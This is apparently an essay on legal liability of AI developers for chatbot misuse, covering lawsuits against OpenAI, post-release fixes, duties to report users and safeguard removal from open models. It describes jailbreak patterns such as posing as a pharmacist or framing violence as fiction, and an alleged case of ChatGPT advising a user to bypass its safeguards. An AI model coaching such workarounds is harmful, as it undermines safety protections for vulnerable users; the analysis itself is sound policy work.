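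In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). The injunction would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). This goes much further than the safeguards the Raines requested, since it would restrict the development of new models as well as ChatGPT itself.

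On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. They filed separate suits in their own courts but used the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also accuse the company of using children's data without proper consent, and some point out that its guardrails are easy to get around. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

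These are all allegations, and nine state courts could reach different conclusions about them. But the legal theory avoids much of the argument over Raine's conduct, because in a deception claim a court compares what a company told the public with what its product did. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers when it had reason to know that a simple excuse would defeat the safeguards, a ban on that excuse in its terms does not help it much.

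OpenAI's better defence in these cases is that it disclosed the limits of its product. The company can cite its warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and its August 2025 blog post saying that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Those disclosures would have to be prominent enough to correct the impression the advertising gave. A parent who saw an advertisement about teenagers' safety may never have seen the blog post, which appeared more than four months after Adam Raine died.

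## Acting on misuse discovered after release

A *hosted* model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can watch how people use it, change it for everyone at once or withdraw it. An open model that people have already downloaded is almost as hard to fix as a faulty ladder, whose maker has to trace the buyers and persuade them to return it. When OpenAI warned that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, for example, it could also change ChatGPT. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o "overly flattering or agreeable", and within about a week OpenAI put users back on the earlier version. Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), from a lawsuit over a mass shooting, quotes the company's explanation that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

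### Legal duties after release

Under the Third Restatement, a US company can have a duty to warn about a danger that it discovers after a sale. The duty depends on whether a reasonable seller would give the warning, judged by four conditions:

- the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk;
- it can identify the people at risk, who probably don't know about it;
- it can reach them with a warning they can act on;
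- the risk is serious enough to justify the cost.

A chatbot developer easily meets the third condition, since it can show every user a message the next time they log in. Not every state recognises this duty, though.

The Restatement generally doesn't require a company to recall or improve products it has already sold, unless the government orders a recall or the company starts one and handles it carelessly. That limit fits hosted models poorly, because someone who opens ChatGPT today gets the version OpenAI has chosen to offer today. The Georgia judges in *Maynard v. Snapchat* made a similar point about new versions of Snap's app. An injured user can therefore argue that the design was defective on the day of the injury, and may not need to rely on a separate duty to warn after sale.

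Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, courts must take into account when a product left its manufacturer's control, which may be long after the sale if the manufacturer keeps updating the software. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, but not if it comes from software under their control or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. They are not responsible for an owner who ignores an update, but this exception does not fit hosted chatbots, whose users have no updates to install.

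Under Article 72 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must actively collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires them to report a *serious incident*, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, to the authorities once they establish that the system caused it or probably did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. A provider that is still investigating can send an incomplete report first.

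These deadlines will matter little before December 2027, when the first high-risk rules take effect, and even then they will not cover many uses of a general chatbot. Another article already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots, to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", but it sets no fixed number of days.

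### From the first report to a tested fix

Suppose a forum user posts a prompt that gets dangerous medication doses out of a chatbot by claiming to come from a hospital pharmacist. The developer first has to confirm that the prompt works. A model's answers vary, so one refusal does not show that the post is fake. Staff should send the prompt many times and also try it on the model version that was running when the post appeared.

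Developers then need to estimate how far the trick has spread and how much harm it could do. A search for the exact wording will miss people who have rephrased it, and a count of messages will overstate the spread if one person has sent hundreds. Developers should act faster when the possible harm is more severe, so, for example, ten accounts that have received potentially lethal dosing advice are more urgent than ten thousand that have received rude jokes.

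If the possible harm is serious, the developer should limit the misuse even before fully understanding it. It can block the prompt, switch off a feature or go back to an earlier model. A crude block will also refuse some legitimate users, such as pharmacists. That may be acceptable for a few days, but the developer should set a date for replacing the block with something more precise.

Researchers have worked on updating filters quickly after a new jailbreak appears. They give a language model one or a few examples of the jailbreak, have it write many variations, and train a filter on the results. In tests, these filters stopped most jailbreaks similar to the original but were less effective against those that differed more. The researchers expect people to keep finding jailbreaks, so they aim to shorten the time each one works. The method does not help people harmed before the developer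 notices the first example.

The developer then needs to test the fix on people who have adapted to the old safeguard, as the Tesla drivers did. Testers who know the pharmacist trick and have several days to find another will reveal more than newcomers who try the fix once. The developer can also check later activity on the accounts that used the old prompt. If these users stop using it, they may have given up, or they may have moved to a new prompt, a second account or another company's chatbot. Some of this movement is tolerable if the alternatives are harder to use or less dangerous.

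Finally, the developer should write down what it knew, what it considered and why it chose as it did, with dates, even if it decided to do nothing. Without this record, the company will struggle to show that a decision that turned out badly was reasonable at the time, although its lawyers may worry that the record will help someone who sues.

OpenAI's changes for teenagers show how one measure can work where another fails. In September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, it introduced parental controls, which let a parent link a teenager's account to their own, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The controls help only if the parent sets them up and the teenager keeps using the linked account. In January 2026, OpenAI added age prediction, which does not depend on parents but misjudges some people's ages.

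On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced tighter rules on violence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* that users whom OpenAI predicts to be under 18 will also get less practical information about weapons, even if a question "appears harmless". When a rule ignores the user's stated reason, people gain nothing by pretending to be writing fiction. The new rules also restrict honest users, such as a historian studying an attack or a 16-year-old who hunts with her family.

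### Knowing about a pattern and knowing about a person

A developer can learn from aggregated logs that some people use its chatbot to plan violence, but not who they are. The natural response is to change the design. If it learns that a particular user is dangerous, it also has to decide whether to ban them, warn a possible victim or call the police. Three sets of lawsuits against OpenAI involve different amounts of knowledge about the user.

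On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured others at Florida State University. Madison Askins, one of the injured, sued OpenAI in July 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT answered Phoenix Ikner's questions about his weapons, when the student union was busiest and how many victims would attract national attention. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that another survivor, Reese Gourley, sued the following month.

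OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss one of the Florida suits. According to Law360, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. Law360 also reports that OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment, and that the widow of one victim has replied that free speech does not shield the company's conduct (*Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

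Askins claims both that OpenAI should have reported Ikner and that ChatGPT should not have answered such a series of questions from anyone. If OpenAI really did not know about Ikner's plan, that is a good answer to the first claim. It is a weaker answer to the second, which depends on what OpenAI knew about its product. Askins also cites OpenAI's policy that staff review conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and may refer an imminent threat to the police. But OpenAI published that policy in August 2025, so it does not show what system was in place in April. Her assertion that Ikner could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT will be hard to prove, since people committed mass shootings long before chatbots existed.

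In the second case, OpenAI flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations and closed her account in June 2025, but did not tell the police. She opened a second account and continued using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the 18-year-old killed two relatives at home and six people at a secondary school, and then herself. Altman later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

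Seven families sued OpenAI in California, and 30 more suits followed from school staff and students (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia sued in September, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). The province bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*), and no court has yet tested their account.

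*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the families' cases heard in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, schools, mental health care and gun laws. That may be a sound reason to hold a trial there, but it does not explain why the company did not call the police.

OpenAI took the conversations seriously enough to ban the user, but a ban achieves little by itself. If a banned user returns under another account, the company may not connect it to the history that made the first one alarming. OpenAI has since promised to improve its detection of returning users, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The families still have to show that a report to the police would have made a difference. Nearly eight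 months passed between the ban and the attack, and the police might have found no grounds to act in June 2025.

On 3 December 2026 a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered that most of the chat logs be released on 8 December, except those about weapons and explosives. She said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems, so these cases are partly about design too. The magazine Mother Jones had reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get past its safeguards by describing shootings as fictional or hypothetical. If the logs confirm this, ChatGPT suggested much the same excuse to her as the Raines say it suggested to their son.

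In the third case, a woman says she told OpenAI herself that one of its users was a danger to her. She sued as Jane Doe in April 2026, alleging that her ex-boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false clinical reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous, which he sent to her family, friends and clients. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports her claim that an automated system deactivated the man's account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that human reviewers restored it the next day although his chats named people he was targeting. When Doe reported him, OpenAI allegedly called her notice "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing more.

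The man was arrested in January 2026, found unfit to stand trial and later released. OpenAI says it suspended his account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier notice Doe describes. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account blocked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Kahn did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault. Doe also wants the court to stop ChatGPT from writing diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people, which would protect people whose stalkers OpenAI doesn't know about.

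### Should developers have to report users?

The best legal precedent for a duty to report is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a case about a student whose killer had told a university therapist of his plans. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Although OpenAI has no therapist's training and no comparable relationship with its hundreds of millions of users, it is in a similar position once a trained reviewer has read a credible threat against a named person, because it may be the only one who knows and a phone call takes little effort.

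Leaving the decision to companies also makes their standards hard to judge. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The number does not show how many conversations staff reviewed or how many of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*), which could supply those figures. Anthropic reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks without publishing a threshold for doing so (Brinsa, 2026, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*).

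The privacy objection is strongest for people who are a danger only to themselves. If they expect a chatbot to report them to the police, some will stop confiding in it, and an armed officer may make a crisis worse. OpenAI's August 2025 policy excluded self-harm from police referrals for privacy reasons. A threat to someone else is a better reason to break a confidence, but a broad duty to report would also expose novelists, angry people who don't intend to act, and political dissidents in countries where the police are dangerous.

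False alarms are a problem because attackers are so rare. Suppose, with invented rates, that a chatbot has 900 million users and that one in 10 million is planning an attack, which makes 90 people. An automated detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of everyone else:

Correct flags: 90 × 0.9 = 81

False flags: 900,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 9,000

Fewer than 1% of the people flagged are planning an attack. If human reviewers refer 80% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones to the police, about 65 reports would be correct and 90 would be wrong, and 25 attackers would still go unreported. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these attackers but send the police to many more innocent users.

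These objections are strong against a duty to report everyone whom software flags, but much weaker against a duty to act when reviewers have found a credible threat to someone else or a threatened person has reported the account. Doe's notice, for instance, required no new search of anyone's private messages. Federal privacy law does not obviously prevent action either. OpenAI argued that the Stored Communications Act protected Van Rootselaar's logs, but Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The Act also has an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death.

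However, a duty that begins only when a company finds a threat gives it a reason to search less. US law on child sexual abuse material already has this weakness. Online services must report the material once they know about it, but the law does not require them to search for it, and a service that never searched would have much less to report. OpenAI does search, and in November 2026 it released a new detection tool, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

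### The incentive not to look

Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* describes the same problem across AI law. Ordinary people can't predict how an AI system will fail, because its mistakes are often unlike a human's. The developer could find out with enough testing, but what it finds may later count against it, so those best able to foresee a harm have the least reason to try.

A calculation with invented figures shows how this could affect a company. Suppose that checking for a particular misuse costs $1 million, and that there is a 20% chance of finding a problem that would cost $10 million to fix. If nobody fixes it, it will do $50 million of harm. The expected costs are:

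Checking, and fixing any problem: $1 million + 0.2 × $10 million = $3 million

Harm to users if nobody checks: 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million

Society is better off if the company checks. But if the company pays only for harms it knew about, it saves $3 million by not checking.

Under a "should have known" standard, the company also pays if a careful developer would have found the problem. If courts find this in a proportion *s* of cases, not checking costs the company an average of $10 million × *s*, so checking is cheaper only if *s* is above 30%. Negligence law and the US duty to warn after sale already use this standard. The standard's weakness is that a court has to work out what an investigation that never happened would have found. An expert witness may also struggle to show that a careful company would have looked if no company in the industry does.

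Rane writes mainly about unexpected behaviour by AI systems, but the argument also applies to misuse because the developer holds the logs. Rane overstates how secretive developers are, however. Rane writes that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no tests of how their systems could go wrong, yet OpenAI has published results on self-harm conversations, and Anthropic on jailbreaks. Companies also have their own reasons to look for problems, including protecting their reputation and improving the product. It would be more accurate to complain that they choose what to test and what to release. British Columbia's privacy commissioner had to order OpenAI to produce documents about Tumbler Ridge, and the company is challenging the order in court, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

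Compulsory testing would take away the choice of whether to test. In the example, a company that has to spend the $1 million on testing anyway would then spend $10 million fixing the problem to avoid paying for $50 million of harm. Rane wants independent testers to use a representative sample of real uses, and wants courts to ask whether the developer left out unpleasant results. Both would help, since a company that designs its own tests can make them easy to pass. But testers can only look for misuses that somebody has thought of, and a fixed test goes out of date as users adapt. The AI Act's duty to keep collecting data after release is a better model for dealing with misuse, although it involves more monitoring.

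Rane's other main remedy is a pair of legal presumptions. Courts would assume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it for decisions that could seriously harm someone. A developer could rebut these presumptions with published analyses of its system's behaviour, independent tests, and data and code that others can check. A developer that had not investigated would have no such evidence and would probably lose. This remedy most directly counters the incentive not to investigate, because ignorance would no longer help the company.

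The second presumption suits a company that sells a hiring tool better than one that runs a general chatbot, whose users decide for themselves whether to ask about a job application or a drug dose. Rane's proposal for a review before anyone puts a tested system to a new use has the same limitation. In the main example, a tool trained to help with bail decisions is later sold for sentencing, so an identifiable company chose the new use. Nobody proposes a chatbot's new uses in advance, so a workable version might require a review once the developer's logs show that a certain number of people rely on the chatbot for something risky that it was not tested for.

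Rane also suggests safe harbours, meaning legal protection for developers that volunteer what they know about dangers, at least in low-risk or exceptional cases. Protecting developers from all liability in return for disclosure would leave injured people without compensation. A narrower version could spare a developer punitive damages if it looked for the misuse, disclosed what it found and fixed it promptly, while victims kept their right to compensation. That would still be valuable to a company, as the punitive damages against Tesla show.

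## Dividing responsibility between developers and others

Even a developer that looks hard for misuse and fixes it quickly can end up in court because of people it has never heard of. Suppose a developer trains a language model to refuse requests for help with hurting people, then publishes it for anyone to download. A hobbyist retrains the model to stop refusing and puts the new version online for free. A small company builds a chat app on that version and advertises it as the chatbot that never lectures. A man asks the app how many of his sleeping tablets would knock out his flatmate if he put them in her drink. He follows the answer, and she spends a month in hospital, with losses of $1 million.

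The man is most to blame and may go to prison, but he has no savings, and nobody knows who the hobbyist is. Whether the flatmate gets any compensation therefore depends on what the law requires of the app company and the developer. Real victims face similar choices about whom to sue. Ashley St. Clair's lawsuit over the sexual images that Grok made of her names the tool's creator but not the users who requested them, according to National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026).

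### The cheapest preventer

Many legal scholars would put liability on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, an idea Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). In the example, the man knew what he was going to do and could have prevented the harm at no cost. But the threat of damages does little to deter someone who cannot pay them, and he was already risking prison.

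The app company could also see the danger. It chose a model that it knew would not refuse, and its advertising was bound to attract people whom other chatbots had turned away. It receives every request, so it could filter the dangerous ones. Other businesses that adapt someone else's model may have a better excuse. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that such a business may know little about how the original developer built the model, and they cite research in which retraining a model on harmless data accidentally weakened its safeguards.

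The hobbyist also knew what he was doing and could have kept the altered model to himself, but the law can't easily reach him. The developer could be almost certain that somebody would strip out the refusals, though it couldn't know who would use the altered model or for what. It can't see requests to copies that run on other people's computers, so its main chance to prevent the harm came before release. For instance, it could have left detailed information about drugs out of the training data.

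Suppose that a filter costs the app company $300,000, and that leaving out the drug information would cost $20 million, mostly in lost usefulness to pharmacists, carers and other honest users. If only one app uses the altered model, the app company is by far the cheaper preventer. But if 100 apps use it, their filters would cost $30 million in total. The developer becomes the cheaper preventer above

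$20,000,000 ÷ $300,000 ≈ 67 apps

This assumes that both precautions work equally well and that every app company would install a filter. A company that advertises that its app doesn't refuse requests probably wouldn't. The party that can prevent misuse most cheaply can therefore change as a model spreads, even though nobody has altered the model again.

Sometimes the victim can take the cheapest precaution. A commenter on *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that putting an heirloom in a vault is cheaper than making a backpack that can't carry stolen goods. This reasoning doesn't apply to the flatmate, who had no reason to guard a drink in her own kitchen.

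### When a modifier takes over the developer's duties

If the app company sold its chatbot to hospitals for deciding which emergency patients to treat first, Article 25 of the EU's AI Act would make the company the provider, because the chatbot would have a new, high-risk purpose. The original provider would lose that role but would still have to give the company information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Each hospital would be a deployer. Article 26 would require it to assign trained staff to oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months, and, if the system appeared dangerous, stop using it and tell the provider.

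A general chat app is not usually high-risk, so these rules would do little for the flatmate. The Act also regulates general-purpose models, and Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. According to research that Williams and colleagues cite, retraining a model to remove its safeguards typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, so the hobbyist would fall far below the threshold. The threshold spares thousands of small developers who make harmless changes, but it also misses people who remove safeguards, because doing so takes very little computing power.

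Under the Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. The hobbyist probably escapes this rule because he gave his version away, but the app company doesn't, because it sells the app under its own name. If the app is defective, a court cannot reduce what the company owes the flatmate just because the man's crime also contributed to her injury. If several companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from any one of them.

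Her claim against the original developer would be less certain. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that publishes a free model to win customers might not qualify. The developer could also argue that the defect did not exist at release, when the model still refused such requests.

In both laws, a modifier's responsibility can depend on whether the change was "substantial". Two American proposals use similar concepts. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal product liability law for AI. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill for states to adopt, written in 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

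| Rule | When a change counts as substantial |
|---|---|
| AI Act | The provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose |
| Product Liability Directive | Product safety rules treat it as substantial or, if they set no threshold, the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee it and it makes the product more dangerous |
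| AI LEAD Act | The developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate it, and it changes the product's purpose, use, function or design |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | The developer could not reasonably foresee how it would change the model's abilities, behaviour or risks, and it caused the harm |

All four definitions depend partly on what the original developer foresaw. The more predictable a change is, the more likely the original developer is to remain responsible. That makes sense for a carmaker that knows owners will fit bigger wheels. For an open model, the result is odd. Everyone expects people to remove the safeguards, so the most dangerous common modification may not count as substantial. The two European definitions also refer to what the developer foresaw in its own assessment, which might tempt a developer to leave an obvious risk out of that assessment.

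### Openly released models

Altered models are very common. Williams and colleagues report that in early 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face was hosting more than 900,000 models, many of which appeared to be modified versions of others. That figure includes all the models developers had shared there, whether or not they were dangerous. Most people who modify a model want it to do a particular job better, such as summarising medical notes, and some improve its safety.

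Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models. They suggest that the link between a modification and a harm is hard to prove, and that journalists usually report how someone misused a system without asking which model it ran on. The scarcity of cases is therefore weak evidence that modified models are safe. The difficulty of tracing harm to a model is also a problem for anyone who wants to sue, since they would need to find out which version of which model was used.

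Williams and colleagues cite studies in which researchers reversed the safety training of open models at relatively low cost while largely preserving the models' abilities. Developers that keep their models on their own servers face some of the same problems. Researchers used OpenAI's customisation service to covertly retrain GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions. But OpenAI can fix such a vulnerability or close an account, whereas the developer of an open model cannot recall the copies.

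If the original developer could have foreseen that someone would remove the model's refusals, that should count against the developer, but the flatmate would still have to propose a feasible safer design. She couldn't propose the refusals that the hobbyist removed, because the developer had already included them. She would have to argue that the developer should have trained the model on different data or not released it openly.

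It is sensible to judge an open release by what the model can do once its safeguards are removed. If the model without them tells people only what a pharmacy leaflet does, withholding it would prevent little harm. But a developer shouldn't rely on refusals that others can remove when the model can guide someone through making a biological weapon. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, courts would similarly consider whether the developer had tested removing the safeguards before release.

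The objection to this approach is that it could end open releases. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that any liability regime would in practice hold the developers of open models strictly liable, because a closed model can always have stronger protections. He is right that a closed model would often look like the safer alternative, but the risk-utility test also includes what users would lose, such as the ability to study a model, adapt it and run it without sending private information to a company. Ball thought in 2025 that these benefits probably outweighed the added risks at the frontier, but that this could change as models became more capable.

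### The case for shielding developers

People who want to protect developers from liability for misuse start with the user's choice. They argue that the man decided to drug his flatmate, and that a knife or a medical textbook could also have helped him hurt her. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds an economic argument. Designing against mistakes is often worthwhile because one change saves millions of people from having to be careful all the time, but this is often not true of designing against malice. A malicious user loses nothing by refraining, and if he doesn't refrain, he will look for a way around the safeguards.

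Developers also can't tell what the user of a general tool intends. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in a 2024 essay that safety is not a property of a model, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on its context. Their example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to trick someone into opening a dangerous link. The email may look like any message about an urgent deadline, and the harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model can't access. Developers couldn't stop models from writing phishing emails without stopping them from writing emails altogether. Email services, which can check the link, are better placed to catch the fraud.

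This argument is persuasive for phishing and explains why an app company or another deployer should often be the one to act. It is much weaker when the user states the harmful purpose in the conversation. The man told the app what he intended, and the Raines say their son did the same. A model can refuse a request like the man's without any other information about the user.

Ball compares the role AI will play in the economy to that of electricity and the telephone network, whose providers have extensive protection from liability when customers misuse their services. A person who loses money to a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. He also thinks foreseeability can't limit liability for AI, because intelligence is involved in everything people do. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence, and asks whether the person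 who sells the water should be held responsible for everything the drinkers do afterwards.

The telephone comparison is weak because a chatbot writes its own words instead of carrying its customers' words, as a phone company does. An AI developer also has less of an excuse than the seller of the spring water, because a model can refuse to help with a poisoning. Ball accepts that many of the industries he mentions are among the most heavily regulated in the US. He wants government-supervised standards to do what lawsuits do now.

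His practical complaints about lawsuits are stronger. He cites estimates that victims receive roughly half of what defendants pay in US injury cases, compared with about 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that used models from the Chinese company Alibaba and from Anthropic. If someone misused it and hurt an American, Anthropic would be by far the easiest company to sue, even if it had contributed least to the harm.

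Liability can also lead developers to make their systems refuse too often, as in the earlier filter example, because developers aren't liable for the help that users lose. The commenter who stressed malice worried that one rare, disastrous misuse could bankrupt a company whose product did far more good than harm.

### The case for holding developers liable

The argument for liability also starts with users, but it depends on there being millions of them. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (johnswentworth, 2023) argues that if enough people use a product, some are certain to make mistakes and some are certain to misuse it on purpose, so telling them not to will predictably fail. It gives the example of an aircraft whose flap and landing-gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the wheels by mistake as they landed. Their commanders could have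 kept blaming them, but a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever solved the problem.

He applies the argument to malice as well as error, but the aircraft story only supports it for error. No pilot wanted to land without wheels, so the rubber wheel didn't have to stop anyone who meant harm. Some precautions do work against malice, however. An immobiliser stops most car thieves, and Grok's rivals refused requests to undress strangers in images. The commenter's objection is a good reason not to demand protection against every determined attacker, but it doesn't justify leaving out an inexpensive safeguard that stops ordinary ones.

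johnswentworth also stresses that liability is not a ban. He describes a steam railway whose sparks sometimes set fire to a farmer's crops. If the railway has to pay for the fires, it may decide to keep running and accept the cost, because the trains are worth more than the crops. A ban would stop the trains even if everyone was better off with them.

A developer with many customers can spread such a cost widely. Suppose that a hosted chatbot has 50 million users and that misuse injures ten people a year, each with losses of $1 million. Compensating all of them would cost

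$10,000,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = $0.20 per user a year

A developer that sells subscriptions to its model could raise its price to cover the cost of liability, and few subscribers would notice the increase. But a developer that gives its model away has no price to raise, and a company that pays for injuries it could not have prevented is acting as an insurer. Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, because no company can pay out more than it has. Safety rules that apply before release are a better way to deal with those disasters.

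The developer also knows most about the model. The Future of Life Institute argues that frontier developers have almost exclusive access to the training data, test results and design choices that determine whether a model is reasonably safe, and that they use contracts to push liability onto companies that are much less able to test the model. Lawyers do recommend such contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) suggests that suppliers could forbid clients from modifying the suppliers' models or using them for mental health, and require clients to cover the cost of lawsuits over modifications or high-risk uses.

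A contract like that divides the costs between the companies but doesn't stop the victim from suing any of them. The claims against Google in *Garcia* went ahead on the theories that it had supplied a component and aided the app's developer. Bloomberg Government concludes that the whole AI supply chain could face claims, but that reads a lot into one preliminary ruling about an unusually involved supplier.

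Neither side's argument covers every kind of misuse. The case for shielding developers from responsibility is strongest when the model cannot detect the harmful purpose, the deployer has information the developer lacks, or someone has altered the product in ways the developer could not control. It is weakest when the developer runs the system, sees the harmful purpose in the conversation, and has chosen not to use an easy safeguard.

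### The same injury under different rules

Suppose that a jury blames the man for 60% of the flatmate's injury, the app company for 25%, the hobbyist for 10% and the developer for 5%. The app company has gone bankrupt. If each party pays only its own share, she will probably collect $50,000, all from the developer.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer would be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous product even if it had exercised "all possible care", according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The only exception is for harm caused by a substantial modification. It probably wouldn't apply here, because the developer could easily have anticipated the hobbyist's change. The bill would also treat a deployer as a developer if it intentionally used a system contrary to its intended use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section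 AI LEAD Act*. Its definition of a deployer includes private users, so the man would be liable too, though that would do little to help the flatmate.

If the app company had survived, the bill might have let it out of the case. According to the National Law Review, deployers can ask a court to dismiss them if the developer is available and solvent. The flatmate could still sue the developer, but the app company would have less reason to install the $300,000 filter. The company would face a greater risk of liability if the developer was abroad and out of reach, or if a court regarded the company's choice of a stripped model as misuse.

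Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, more of the parties could be liable. If a court found the model defective, the developer and others in the supply chain whose conduct legally caused the injury would be *jointly and severally* liable, so the flatmate could collect the whole $1 million from any of them. Because the others are bankrupt, penniless or anonymous, she would collect it from the developer. The developer could then try to recover the other 95% from them, but would probably fail.

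The developer would have trouble using the bill's exception for substantial alteration. It would have to prove that the alteration was substantial and caused the harm, and the bill's definition of such an alteration excludes any change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable", which describes the removal of an open model's safeguards almost perfectly. The developer's best defence would be that the model was not defective. Courts would consider whether its safeguards were "reasonably robust" against removal, which is a hard test for an open model to pass.

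This bill gives developers strong reasons to test stripped models and to be careful about releasing them. It would also make them keep records for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them, so they would gain less by not looking for problems. App companies would still have a reason to install filters, and no contract could make them cover the developer's liability. But a developer that was 5% to blame could have to pay all the damages, and might therefore publish no capable models at all. The bill also defines "frontier AI developer" broadly, as anyone who develops or maintains a model with certain general and dangerous capabilities, whatever the cost of training, so the term might include hobbyists.

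Ball's safe harbour would lead to the opposite result. Developers could choose to have a private body, licensed and supervised by the government, certify that they met its safety standards, with an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue them in tort (the law of negligence and product liability) for harm from other people's misuse. A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the model's developer was certified and had behaved reasonably, it would owe the flatmate nothing, and nobody else could pay her.

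This proposal gives developers an incentive to pass the audit but little financial reason to exceed the standard. Much therefore depends on how strict the standard is, and certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient. Ball answers that the government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer it had certified. He also suggests variations, such as withdrawing the safe harbour for misuse that causes more than $500 million of property damage or a certain number of deaths, but these would not help someone with an ordinary injury. A compensation fund paid for by certified developers would fill that gap, but Ball's outline doesn't include one.

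In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended protecting developers from some liability without requiring a certificate. States would not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Drugging a flatmate is unlawful, so the developer could use this rule to contest her claim. The Raine family's case looks different, because their son was the product's user and suicide is not a crime in California.

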